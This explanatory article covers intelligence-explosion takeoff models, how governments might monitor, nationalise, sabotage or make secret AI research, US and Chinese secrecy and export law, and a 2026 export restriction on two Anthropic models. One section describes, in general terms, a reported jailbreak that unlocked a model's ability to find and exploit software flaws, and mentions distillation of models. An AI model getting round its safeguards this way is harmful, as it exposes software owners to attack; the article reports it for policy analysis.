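# State secrecy, military restriction and preventive action before an intelligence explosion

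## What an intelligence explosion is and why states would treat it as a security matter

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) in which AI systems improve AI research, the research yields better AI systems, and each gain speeds the next. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. He reasoned that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Several companies now explicitly aim to automate AI research. The first country to go through an intelligence explosion might become far stronger than every other country. Governments that expect this can make the technology secret, restrict who may use it, take over the companies that build it, or try to stop a foreign rival by sabotage or attack.

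The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. It ends in superintelligence, which *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, from the US nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes as "AI systems that surpass humans in nearly every domain". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. A slow takeoff leaves time to negotiate treaties and work out how to enforce them, whereas a fast one could be over before anyone outside the project notices.

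Bostrom expects a takeoff, if one comes, to be quick, and he gives a small model to show how that could happen. Capability rises at a rate equal to the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, divided by how hard the system is to improve. Suppose that people supply a constant effort *c*, that the system adds effort equal to its own capability *I*, and that improvement gets easier in proportion as capability grows. Then

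$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{c + I}{1/I} = (c + I)\,I$$

In a model that Bostrom offers only as an illustration, an AI system's capability doubles every 18 months while people do all the work of improving it. Once the system contributes as much as the people do, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months. Most of this acceleration comes from the assumption that improvement keeps getting easier. If the difficulty stays constant, the same model gives ordinary exponential growth.

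If growth accelerates like this, a short lead can become a very large one. Bostrom imagines two projects that each need a year to get from human level to superintelligence, with one six months ahead of the other. If progress is slow for the first nine months and very fast for the last three, the leader reaches superintelligence three months before the follower's fast phase begins. He calls the result a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals.

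Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of Situational Awareness, that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". It is less clear what the military advantage would be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports fears that superintelligence might find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make possible an impenetrable missile defence. Either would neutralise the enemy's nuclear deterrent. The paper also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them, and other analysts who think espionage would soon erase any lead.

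The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised an older objection, about scale, in an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter (KatjaGrace 2014, *Superintelligence 7*). He argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget could become a thousand times more productive and still be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought someone was much more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to seize the world's resources. He agreed that a very fast jump in capability, especially one that surprised the world, would give a decisive advantage. His objection is much weaker for a state that already has an army and takes the company over than for a company acting alone.

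### What an explosion would need, and what outsiders could see of it

Some of the enabling technologies are physical: chips, the machines that make them, electric power, and data centres. The rest are knowledge, including training methods, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model), and AI systems that can do AI research. In a 2026 report, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, urges Washington to address both kinds through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking tools, enough electricity and data centres at home, and security guidelines to protect weights from theft.

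Chips and buildings, which an outsider can count at least in principle, account for only part of AI progress. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) trace part of this progress to the computing power used in training, which has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. They trace the rest to algorithmic efficiency (how much capability a given amount of computing yields), which can improve without new buildings, and to improvements that developers add after the main training run.

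A takeoff driven by software alone would show few outward signs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls AI progress "self-sustaining acceleration" if it speeds up with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. A developer's methods would improve month by month while its chip count, power use and staff numbers stayed level.

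The company need not release the results either. IFP warns that automated research could widen the gap between the models a leading company uses internally and those it offers to the public. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concedes in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that benchmarks of public models cannot reveal how far AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles".

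A foreign government could know where a takeoff might happen, because the data centres would have to exist already, but it would struggle to tell whether one had begun.

### Bostrom's forecast of what governments would do

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether national or international authorities would see an intelligence explosion coming. In 2014 he saw little sign that intelligence agencies were looking for one, which he attributed to a widely shared belief that superintelligence was a long way off. He expected that to change once prestigious scientists commonly believed there was a substantial chance that superintelligence was "just around the corner". The major agencies would then probably start watching the relevant groups and individuals. Governments could promptly nationalise any project that showed enough progress, and if political leaders were convinced of the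 risk, they might regulate or outlaw civilian work in sensitive areas.

He also expected states to act abroad. A powerful state might try to acquire a foreign project by espionage, theft, kidnapping, bribery, threats or conquest. If it could not, it might destroy the project, especially where the host country had no effective deterrent. An attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later is called preventive action, and scholars of war have developed a large body of theory about it.

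Bostrom thought it would be fairly easy for an agency to keep track of the leading project, because it need only follow the few groups with the most resources. Stopping all unauthorised work would be much harder, because many small teams and individuals can make at least some progress. Projects that need a lot of physical equipment are easier to find, but Bostrom thought AI research would be hard to detect because it took only a personal computer, and some of the theory took only pen and paper. Even so, he thought an agency could identify most of the people capable of the work, because they publish, attend conferences, post on forums and write to one another.

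A project designed from the start to be secret could hide behind an ordinary software company, and only skilled analysts reading the code would find out what it was for. Agencies never have enough of these analysts, so they could examine only a few suspects this way.

Training compute is growing 4.5-fold a year, and the leading projects now need enormous data centres rather than a personal computer, which moves them towards Bostrom's easy case. His hard case would return if someone found a method that needed far less computing.

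Bostrom also allowed that governments might not see an intelligence explosion coming. Some breakthroughs are hard to forecast, industry might lobby against warnings, and officials might avoid the subject if it became entangled in religious or political controversy. Even a correct warning can fail to persuade a leader. Bostrom notes that President Roosevelt stayed sceptical of the atomic bomb project after it had reached full scale. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in September 2026 President Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax" after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown, which partly fits Bostrom's worry about controversy. But a leader who dismisses a technology's dangers may still want it badly, and US agencies may still be watching foreign projects.

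The sociologist Mark Carrigan finds the forecast naive for a different reason. In *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, he objects to the assumption that technology firms stand outside the national security apparatus, because he thinks they are already closely tied to it. If he is right, a government may learn what its own companies are doing without sending agencies to investigate them, and may get much of what it wants without nationalising any of them. The objection does not apply to foreign projects, where the state has no such ties.

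Bostrom's trigger, a common belief among scientists, has been partly met. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and they note that the estimated date has quickly moved earlier since then. IFP reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. IFP still sees a need for intelligence agencies to improve how they collect and analyze information on foreign AI work.

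### How much AI research AI systems now do

The most detailed figures come from the companies themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed internal work records, including Slack messages, and graded the work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). "Leads" is AL4, meaning the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, a range that includes close collaboration under human direction, and none was at AL5.

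The same month, OpenAI reported that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI also counted 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) explains that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

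Numbers that a company produces about itself warrant caution. In May 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. It criticized the staff survey for its sample size and for the coarseness and framing of its questions, among other things. The review predates the September index, which uses work records instead of a survey, so it does not refute the 26%.

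AI can also lead a high share of the work without a matching gain in speed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic described its research as significantly faster thanks to AI but did not believe it was moving twice as fast. IFP notes that Anthropic's benchmarking suggests a new, higher trend since its Mythos models, while independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

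### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback would have to be. Their basic model follows algorithmic efficiency (*A*), the pace at which people and AI systems improve it (*Ȧ*), and AI capability (*C*). They measure each link by an elasticity (*ε*), the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. Progress speeds up by itself, with labour and training compute constant, if

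$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The left-hand term measures the effect of past discoveries on new ones. The product measures the feedback loop through AI, in which better algorithms make more capable systems, which find better algorithms. With invented values of 0.4 for the left-hand term, 0.5 for the effect of capability on research and 0.8 for the effect of algorithms on capability, the total is 0.8 and growth fizzles out. If the effect of capability on research rises to 0.9, the total becomes 1.12, which is enough for progress to accelerate.

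In roughly measurable terms, the condition holds if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues put the figure at around 9% since the launch of coding agents, so on their estimate the loop does not yet sustain itself. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it relies on reported speed-ups among AI engineers, which are hard to check. They think this figure has been rising and do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

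Others doubt that an intelligence explosion will ever happen. The philosopher David Thorstad rejects the idea as a whole in "Against the singularity hypothesis" (2025). "Singularity" is another name for the explosion and what follows it. Rendall and colleagues, who take the prospect seriously, list his paper among what might be the strongest pieces against it.

Economics offers several reasons to doubt that machines designing better machines would lead to an explosion, as Good thought they "unquestionably" would. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, even fully automated research need not produce one, because ideas may become harder to find faster than the machines improve. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required an ever-growing amount of research effort. Studies of past software and AI progress also put the left-hand term by itself below the threshold.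 The loop can also be held up by a lack of things AI cannot supply, such as human judgement about which experiments are worth running, good data, or computing power for the experiments.

Whether experiments need ever more chips matters to foreign observers as well as economists. If they do, an intelligence explosion would need ever more chips too, which would make it visible. A takeoff driven by software improving without more chips would be the hardest to see, and it is also among the most disputed versions of the idea.

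Cunningham and colleagues also raise the possibility that AI could become very good at optimising AI research without improving much at anything else. A state could then win the race but gain little it could use against a rival.

A counterargument is that AI could increase research effort enough to outweigh diminishing returns. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the research effort of AI systems, on current trends, would grow at least 25-fold a year once it matched that of people. They think this would be enough to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. Returns to research have diminished in the past, but research labour has never grown at anything like that rate, so we can't infer from history that they would diminish fast enough to cancel out such growth. The growth might not continue, however, since it assumes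 more computing hardware every year as well as better software.

Governments may act before anyone settles the question. Rendall and colleagues argue that the mere possibility of world dominance could set off an intense arms race, and that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Some political leaders already believe that the winner takes everything. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as proclaiming, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

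## Legal powers to make AI research secret

A government that wants to keep an AI discovery from its rivals needs a law that covers the discovery. The United States has several laws that might apply, but they were written for weapons, patents, industry and exports. Whether each one applies depends on a specific fact about the information, such as who paid for it, whether it concerns nuclear weapons, or whether a foreigner is about to see it.

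Suppose a private US company finds a training method that cuts the computing needed for a given level of capability tenfold. The company funded the research itself and has not applied for a patent or published anything. A rival that obtained the method could do with its existing chips what would otherwise take ten times as many.

### Classification

Classification is a government's formal decision that information is secret, with penalties for disclosure. The current US rules are President Obama's, published as the Information Security Oversight Office's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An official may classify information only if four conditions all hold:

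- the official has the authority to classify;
- the US government owns the information, controls it, produced it or had someone produce it;
- the information falls into one of the order's categories;
- the official expects its disclosure to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The president, the vice president, agency heads and the officials they appoint for the purpose can classify information. The categories of information they can classify would not be much of an obstacle to making AI research secret, because one of them is "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security". Most classifications expire in ten years or less, but the official can extend this to 25.

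The company's method does not meet the ownership requirement in Executive Order 13526, because no agency owns it, paid for it or produced it. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* describes the whole policy as protecting "government-held information". Showing the method to officials would probably not change its status, because the order defines control as the originating agency's power to regulate access to information, and no agency originated the method.

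If the company had found the method while working on a defence contract, the government could classify it. Under the order, a contractor or grantee who comes across something that seems to need classifying must protect it and send it to the relevant agency. The agency then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it, but Bostrom's fast takeoff would be over within that time.

The government could also buy the method and then classify it as its own property. If the company refused to sell, officials would need authority from Congress to take it. They would also have to pay compensation, because the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). A president can rewrite the executive order without Congress, but the order only directs the executive branch and cannot by itself require secrecy from a company that never agreed to keep the government's secrets.

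The order also protects scientists by forbidding officials to classify basic research that is not clearly related to national security. National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan signed in 1985, gives them broader protection. It commits the government to leave the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and to use classification rather than a vaguer restriction when national security requires control of federally funded work.

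NSDD-189 gives the company little protection. It defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and distinguishes it from proprietary research. A university group that found the same method and meant to publish it would have a much better claim to protection, but that claim would still rest on a presidential policy, which a later president could withdraw.

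### Restricted data

Nuclear secrecy law applies whether or not the government owns the information. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* gives the definition of restricted data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which covers all information concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Such information is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it or writes it down, regardless of who funded the work, and no official has to decide to classify it. Lawyers call it "born secret".

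Officials decide when the secrecy ends. The Energy Department can declassify restricted data. It and the Defense Department can also together move data about the military use of atomic weapons into the ordinary system of defence secrets, under the provision reproduced in Justia's *2021 US Code* (2021).

Arvin Quist writes in a history of classification that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 successor are the only US statutes to establish a programme for restricting the spread of information. The government has used the act against private work at least once. In 2001 the Energy Department classified parts of SILEX, a laser process for enriching uranium that an Australian company had developed with private money.

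The tenfold training method has nothing to do with uranium or bombs, so the Atomic Energy Act does not cover it. If a model trained with the method produced a nuclear weapon design, the design would be restricted data, but the method would still be an ordinary trade secret.

### Secrecy orders on patent applications

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers wholly private inventions, but only after somebody applies for a patent. A US patent application must describe the invention in enough detail for a skilled person to make it, and the Patent Office normally publishes that description. Patent Office staff screen applications against a list of sensitive subjects and send the worrying ones to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent.

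Inventors cannot easily tell what will attract a secrecy order, because the list of subjects is itself classified (Nestor 2026, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*). The latest edition the public can read dates from 1971 and includes inflatable boats and solar generators along with chemical weapons. It also has a category for computers, so software is not an unusual subject for the reviewers.

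The mildest secrecy orders restrict exports but allow other disclosures for legitimate business, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*. The strictest require secure storage and forbid all disclosure. An order lasts a year, but the government can renew it any number of times. An inventor who breaks one risks a $10,000 fine, two years in prison and the loss of the patent.

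At the end of fiscal year 2024, 6,471 invention secrecy orders were in force. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* reports that agencies obtained 356 new orders that year, nearly three times as many as the year before, but none on private inventors without government ties. In *Your patent sucks*, the patent attorney Hansen (2026) gives a newer count of 6,543 orders in force, with 18 orders on private inventors in fiscal 2025. He says he has never had a secrecy order come up in over 25 years of practice.

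These numbers could rise quickly without any new law. In 1991 private inventors received 506 of the 774 new orders, in fields that included semiconductors and software.

An inventor can challenge a secrecy order by petitioning the Patent Office and then appealing to the Secretary of Commerce. Nestor thinks neither is likely to work, since the inventor may not know why the agency objected to the invention. The act promises compensation, but it is hard to prove what an invention would have earned when nobody was allowed to sell it. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, a married couple who invented a defence against heat-seeking missiles, sued the Air Force in 2014 and settled for $63,000 in 2015.

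The act does not apply to the tenfold method because the company has not filed a patent application. The company has good reason not to file. A patent would show every competitor how the method works, and to enforce it the company would have to prove what happened inside a rival's data centre. Filing could also lead to a secrecy order.

Publishing an invention before applying for a patent also weakens the secrecy act. US patent law lets inventors disclose an invention and apply up to a year later. Nestor argues that the America Invents Act, whose rules took effect in 2013, widened the exceptions for earlier disclosures, especially abroad. An AI researcher could post a paper in January and apply in June, when a secrecy order would be pointless. She proposes narrowing those exceptions for inventions that fall under the secrecy act and giving inventors better warning of which subjects are sensitive.

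### Export control

Export controls legally limit the sending of goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or foreign nationals. They can apply without a government contract or patent application, so they are the existing power best suited to the company's method. The Commerce Department runs the main system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of controlled items, including "technology", meaning the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a product.

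An export can take place entirely inside the United States. If an engineer in San Francisco explains a controlled method to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, the law treats the conversation as an export to China and may require a licence. The same applies if the engineer sends a file or leaves the code open on a screen. This "deemed export" rule exempts permanent residents and people with refugee or asylum status. At an AI company with many foreign researchers, a control on one method could prevent part of a team from working on it without a licence.

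No entry on the list covers AI training methods in general, so the company could explain the tenfold method to most foreign employees without a licence. Restrictions on embargoed countries, sanctioned parties and certain military uses would still apply. The government could extend the controls to cover such methods. The 2018 act requires it to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security and control them, after public notice and comment. The department can also act much faster by writing to a single company to tell it that it now needs a licence. It did this in June 2026 with a directive on two Anthropic models. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the directive cited concern over emerging and foundational technologies.

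A company that receives such a letter has few ways to challenge it. The 2018 act exempts most of these decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action, though constitutional claims remain possible. A deliberate violation is punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

Even so, export control does not make a method secret. US citizens may still discuss it among themselves. The regulations generally do not cover information that anyone has made public without restrictions on further sharing, or the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. If the company posted a full description of the tenfold method online, foreigners could read it without a licence. The department has made exceptions to the rule on public information for some encryption software and for computer files that let a machine produce a gun, and it could try to write another for AI.

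A company with such a valuable method would rarely want to publish it. The exemption would matter more if an idealistic founder or a departing researcher wanted to.

### The 2025 control on model weights

The Commerce Department came closest to a general control on AI knowledge in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion dealt mostly with chips, but it also put the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on the export control list. Exporters would have needed a licence to send these weights to most of the world, with easier terms for companies based in the United States and a group of close allies.

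The department exempted published weights from the control, in line with the wider exemption for published information. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best published one, because rivals could already download a more powerful model.

The department, now under the Trump administration, announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it. Most of the requirements would have applied two days later. The department argued that the rule would stifle American innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries.

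Even in force, the rule would have handled the tenfold method badly. It covered weights and not training methods, so the company could have exported the more valuable of the two. The method would also have undermined the threshold. Suppose a model would ordinarily need 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the limit. Trained with the new method, an equally capable model would need

$$\frac{3 \times 10^{26}}{10} = 3 \times 10^{25}$$

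operations, less than a third of the limit, and its weights would need no licence under the rule. Any control that measures computing has to lower its threshold as algorithmic efficiency rises, and a regulator that has not heard about a secret method will not know when to do it.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president power over industry, but not the power to make information secret. The president can require a company to accept government contracts and perform them before other work, and can demand information about industries that matter to national defence.

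President Biden used the power to demand information in his October 2023 order on AI, which made companies report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked that order on his first day in office in January 2025.

This power would be useful for the tenfold method only because officials could use it to learn that the method exists. All the other laws depend on the government already knowing what it wants to control, or on someone submitting it, as a patent applicant does. The act restricts what officials may reveal about confidential business information they obtain, but the company would still be free to publish the method or share it abroad.

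The president probably could not use the act to make the company hand over the method, because the act's definition of "materials" includes technical information only as an accessory to goods. An order to train a model for the military before serving other customers would be easier to defend. The contract for that work could include secrecy terms, and the government could classify discoveries the company made while doing it. The company would still own the method, which predates that work.

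### What the First Amendment allows

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech, and courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, in which the government bans publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying such a ban.

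The government did win a ban lasting a few months in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the activist Howard Morland had pieced together from unclassified sources. The Energy Department argued that the article contained restricted data, and Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction. He distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers partly because the Atomic Energy Act authorised injunctions and partly because wrongly allowing publication might contribute to nuclear war. While the magazine's appeal was pending, a newspaper published similar information, and the government dropped the case. No appeals court has decided whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional.

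Courts have not definitively ruled on the constitutionality of patent secrecy orders either. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) thought that orders on private inventors might be particularly vulnerable as prior restraints, but knew of no such challenge in court. The Damnjanovics raised constitutional claims a year later, but their case settled before a judge ruled on them. The historian Alex Wellerstein thinks officials manage these orders to avoid setting a precedent.

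A lawsuit over encryption in the 1990s tested whether export controls violated the First Amendment. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence. He sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court then withdrew that decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government loosened its rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place.

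*Bernstein* therefore has less legal force than its reputation suggests. The Sixth Circuit did hold in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left open how far national security could justify restrictions.

A paper explaining the tenfold method would clearly count as speech, and the program that carries it out probably would too. Model weights are harder to classify, because nobody can read them as an argument or an explanation. To block the paper's publication, the government would have to show a grave and fairly direct danger. A rival would still need a large data centre and months of training to use the method, and the resulting model would have to be dangerous. Judge Warren accepted a long chain of events in 1979, but his case involved hydrogen bombs and a statute written for them. Without an equivalent statute for AI, the government would have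 a weaker case.

### Whether AI should have a "born secret" rule

In this example, no existing power makes the method secret. The government could restrict its export once officials heard about it, but the company would have no general duty to tell them. Congress could change this by extending the "born secret" rule to AI, which would make defined kinds of research secret from their creation, even in private hands.

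Speed is the best argument for making a whole category of AI research secret by rule. During an intelligence explosion, AI systems might produce useful findings faster than officials could read about them, let alone classify them one at a time. A category rule would apply immediately. It would also cover a founder who wants to publish on principle and an employee who takes an idea to a new job. Trade secret law already punishes theft, including theft on behalf of a foreign government, but it lets owners publish their own secrets.

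A statute would also strengthen the government's position in court, as the Atomic Energy Act did in 1979. Nuclear secrecy works alongside control of plutonium and enriched uranium, which are scarce and without which a bomb design is of little use. AI secrecy could be combined with control of chips in the same way, since a training method is of limited use to anyone who lacks them.

It would be hard to define which AI research to make secret. Restricted data concerns a few physical processes with few civilian uses. But AI training draws on ordinary mathematics and software engineering, and a faster way to multiply matrices might help a weather forecaster as much as an AI company. A definition broad enough to cover the unexpected discovery that matters most would also make routine work at thousands of firms secret.

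The Energy Department's practice for isotope separation suggests a compromise. Research on most new separation methods may begin in the open, and the Department classifies it only when the method shows a reasonable prospect of producing useful amounts of nuclear material. An AI rule could work the same way, with secrecy starting once a method had cut computing needs by a set factor in a large test. But methods that look good in small experiments often work less well at scale, so companies would learn which ones met the threshold only after running the test. By then dozens of employees might know the method, and some might have left the company.

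A rule of this kind would also slow the country that adopted it. In the early years of the nuclear programme, scientists often could not tell what they were allowed to publish or even discuss, and feared breaking the law by accident. An AI company would have to get security clearances for its researchers, which takes months, and some researchers would fail. It would probably also have to cut off foreign collaborators and rebuild its offices. Congress can make information secret in a day, but information would keep leaking from the company for a long time while it put protections in place. Evidence from patents suggests that secrecy also does lasting harm. Inventions that spend five years under a US secrecy order receive about 45% fewer citations, and do not catch up after the order ends.

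US secrecy rules would not bind foreign researchers. If a laboratory in China or France discovered and published a method that was secret in the US, US researchers could face penalties for discussing something the rest of the world was already using. During the cryptography dispute of the 1970s, the National Security Agency considered similar legislation, found it politically unworkable and settled for voluntary review of papers. Secrecy could also hide accidents and safety problems from outside experts, a complaint critics made about nuclear secrecy for decades.

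These objections count heavily against a rule covering all AI research, but much less against a duty to report. The government's most basic problem in the example is that it does not know about the method. A law could require companies above a certain size to tell a small group of cleared officials about any large gain in algorithmic efficiency. Officials could then buy the method, restrict its export or ask a court to delay publication. Reporting would give the government less control than born secrecy, but most researchers could still talk freely to one another, and it would raise fewer First Amendment problems because nobody would need permission to publish. A reporting duty would depend on companies recognising important methods early and reporting them honestly.

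### Secrecy and technology-export law in China

Chinese law gives officials more discretion. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers secrets in science and technology, even if the state neither owns the information nor paid for it. The National Administration of State Secrets Protection and other central bodies set the scope of what is secret, and state bodies and other organisations that handle secrets apply it. Secrets are classified at one of three levels, normally for up to 10, 20 or 30 years. The revision also added rules on "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if released.

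China's export rules broadly resemble the American ones. The Export Control Law of 2020 covers technology as well as goods, and it applies when a Chinese citizen or organisation provides a controlled item to a foreign one, even if nothing crosses a border. A separate catalogue lists technologies that exporters may not send abroad or may send only with a licence. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, China added technology for personalised recommendations and several kinds of interactive AI to the restricted list. That gave Beijing a say over any sale that included TikTok's algorithm. Chinese patent law also requires a secrecy review before anyone applies for a foreign patent on an invention made in China. Similarly, US law generally requires an inventor to file at home first or get a licence.

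If a Chinese company found the tenfold method, officials could declare it a state secret without first buying it or relying on a government contract. The company could not expect a court to protect its right to publish. In that sense China is closer than the United States to having a "born secret" power over AI, although Chinese law still requires someone to designate the information as secret.

The Chinese government does not seem to use this power on all AI research. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, published the weights of its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, along with a paper on how it trained the model. Foreign observers can count what Chinese companies publish, but they have no comparable way to count the methods that officials have told companies to keep secret.

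## Government control over who may use a finished model

Even if a government cannot keep a training method secret, it can try to control who uses the resulting models. The US government took two such steps in June 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to show their most capable models to the government before releasing them. Ten days later the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence.

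### The letter of 12 June

On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The rule took effect immediately and applied both abroad and in the United States, including to foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days earlier. Fable 5 belongs to the same class of models as Mythos 5, but Anthropic built it for general use and added safeguards against its use in cyberattacks.

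Lutnick gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company thought officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. A briefing from the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), cites press reports that another US company had raised the alarm. Researchers had reportedly found a way to reach the model's full hacking abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

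Anthropic disputed how serious this was. It said the technique it had seen amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, which turned up a few minor, already known ones that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also admitted that probably no company could yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so it thought the government's standard would halt nearly all new releases if officials applied it to every company. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government had not published evidence that would let outsiders check how serious it was.

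The letter concerned only foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched off both models for every customer worldwide. It could not reliably screen users by nationality, as Tech Policy Press explains. American security teams therefore lost a tool for defending their own systems.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The Commerce Department cited both its power over emerging technologies and a rule against exports that might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. According to Just Security, the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But an exported chip physically leaves the country, whereas a Fable 5 user sends the model a question and gets an answer back.

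In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the internet is not an export if nobody hands over source code or other technology. Mayer Brown notes that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department did not already have that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* draws a comparison with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States does not count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

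The department's best defence is probably the risk of distillation, in which a rival puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can transfer much of a model's ability, access to the model gives away some of the technology. The rule on object code weakens this defence, because a determined user could also extract something valuable from object code.

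Before Lutnick's letter became public, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein wrote in Lawfare that the order's legal framework was "facially plausible." He has also suggested that a single answer from a model might count as controlled technology if it contained information someone needed to build a controlled item. The letter named no such answers or items.

Even if using a model is an export, Lutnick applied the ban to all foreigners, while the military-intelligence rule concerns only a short list of countries. Mayer Brown found no precedent for this, though it accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser quoted by Gizmodo, thought the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". On 23 June an Anthropic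 customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

### How access returned

Anthropic restored access to its models by negotiating. On 26 June Lutnick let it restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", a group of roughly 100 companies and federal agencies according to Quartz (2026). Foreign employees of these partners and of Anthropic could use Mythos 5, but Fable 5 remained unavailable.

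On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to several conditions, including proactive work on security problems. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a statement in which Lutnick referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Other companies could not tell from this how well a model must resist jailbreaks to stay on sale.

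The withdrawal came a week after the customer sued. The customer got what it wanted, but the department remained free to claim the same power again.

### Executive Order 14409

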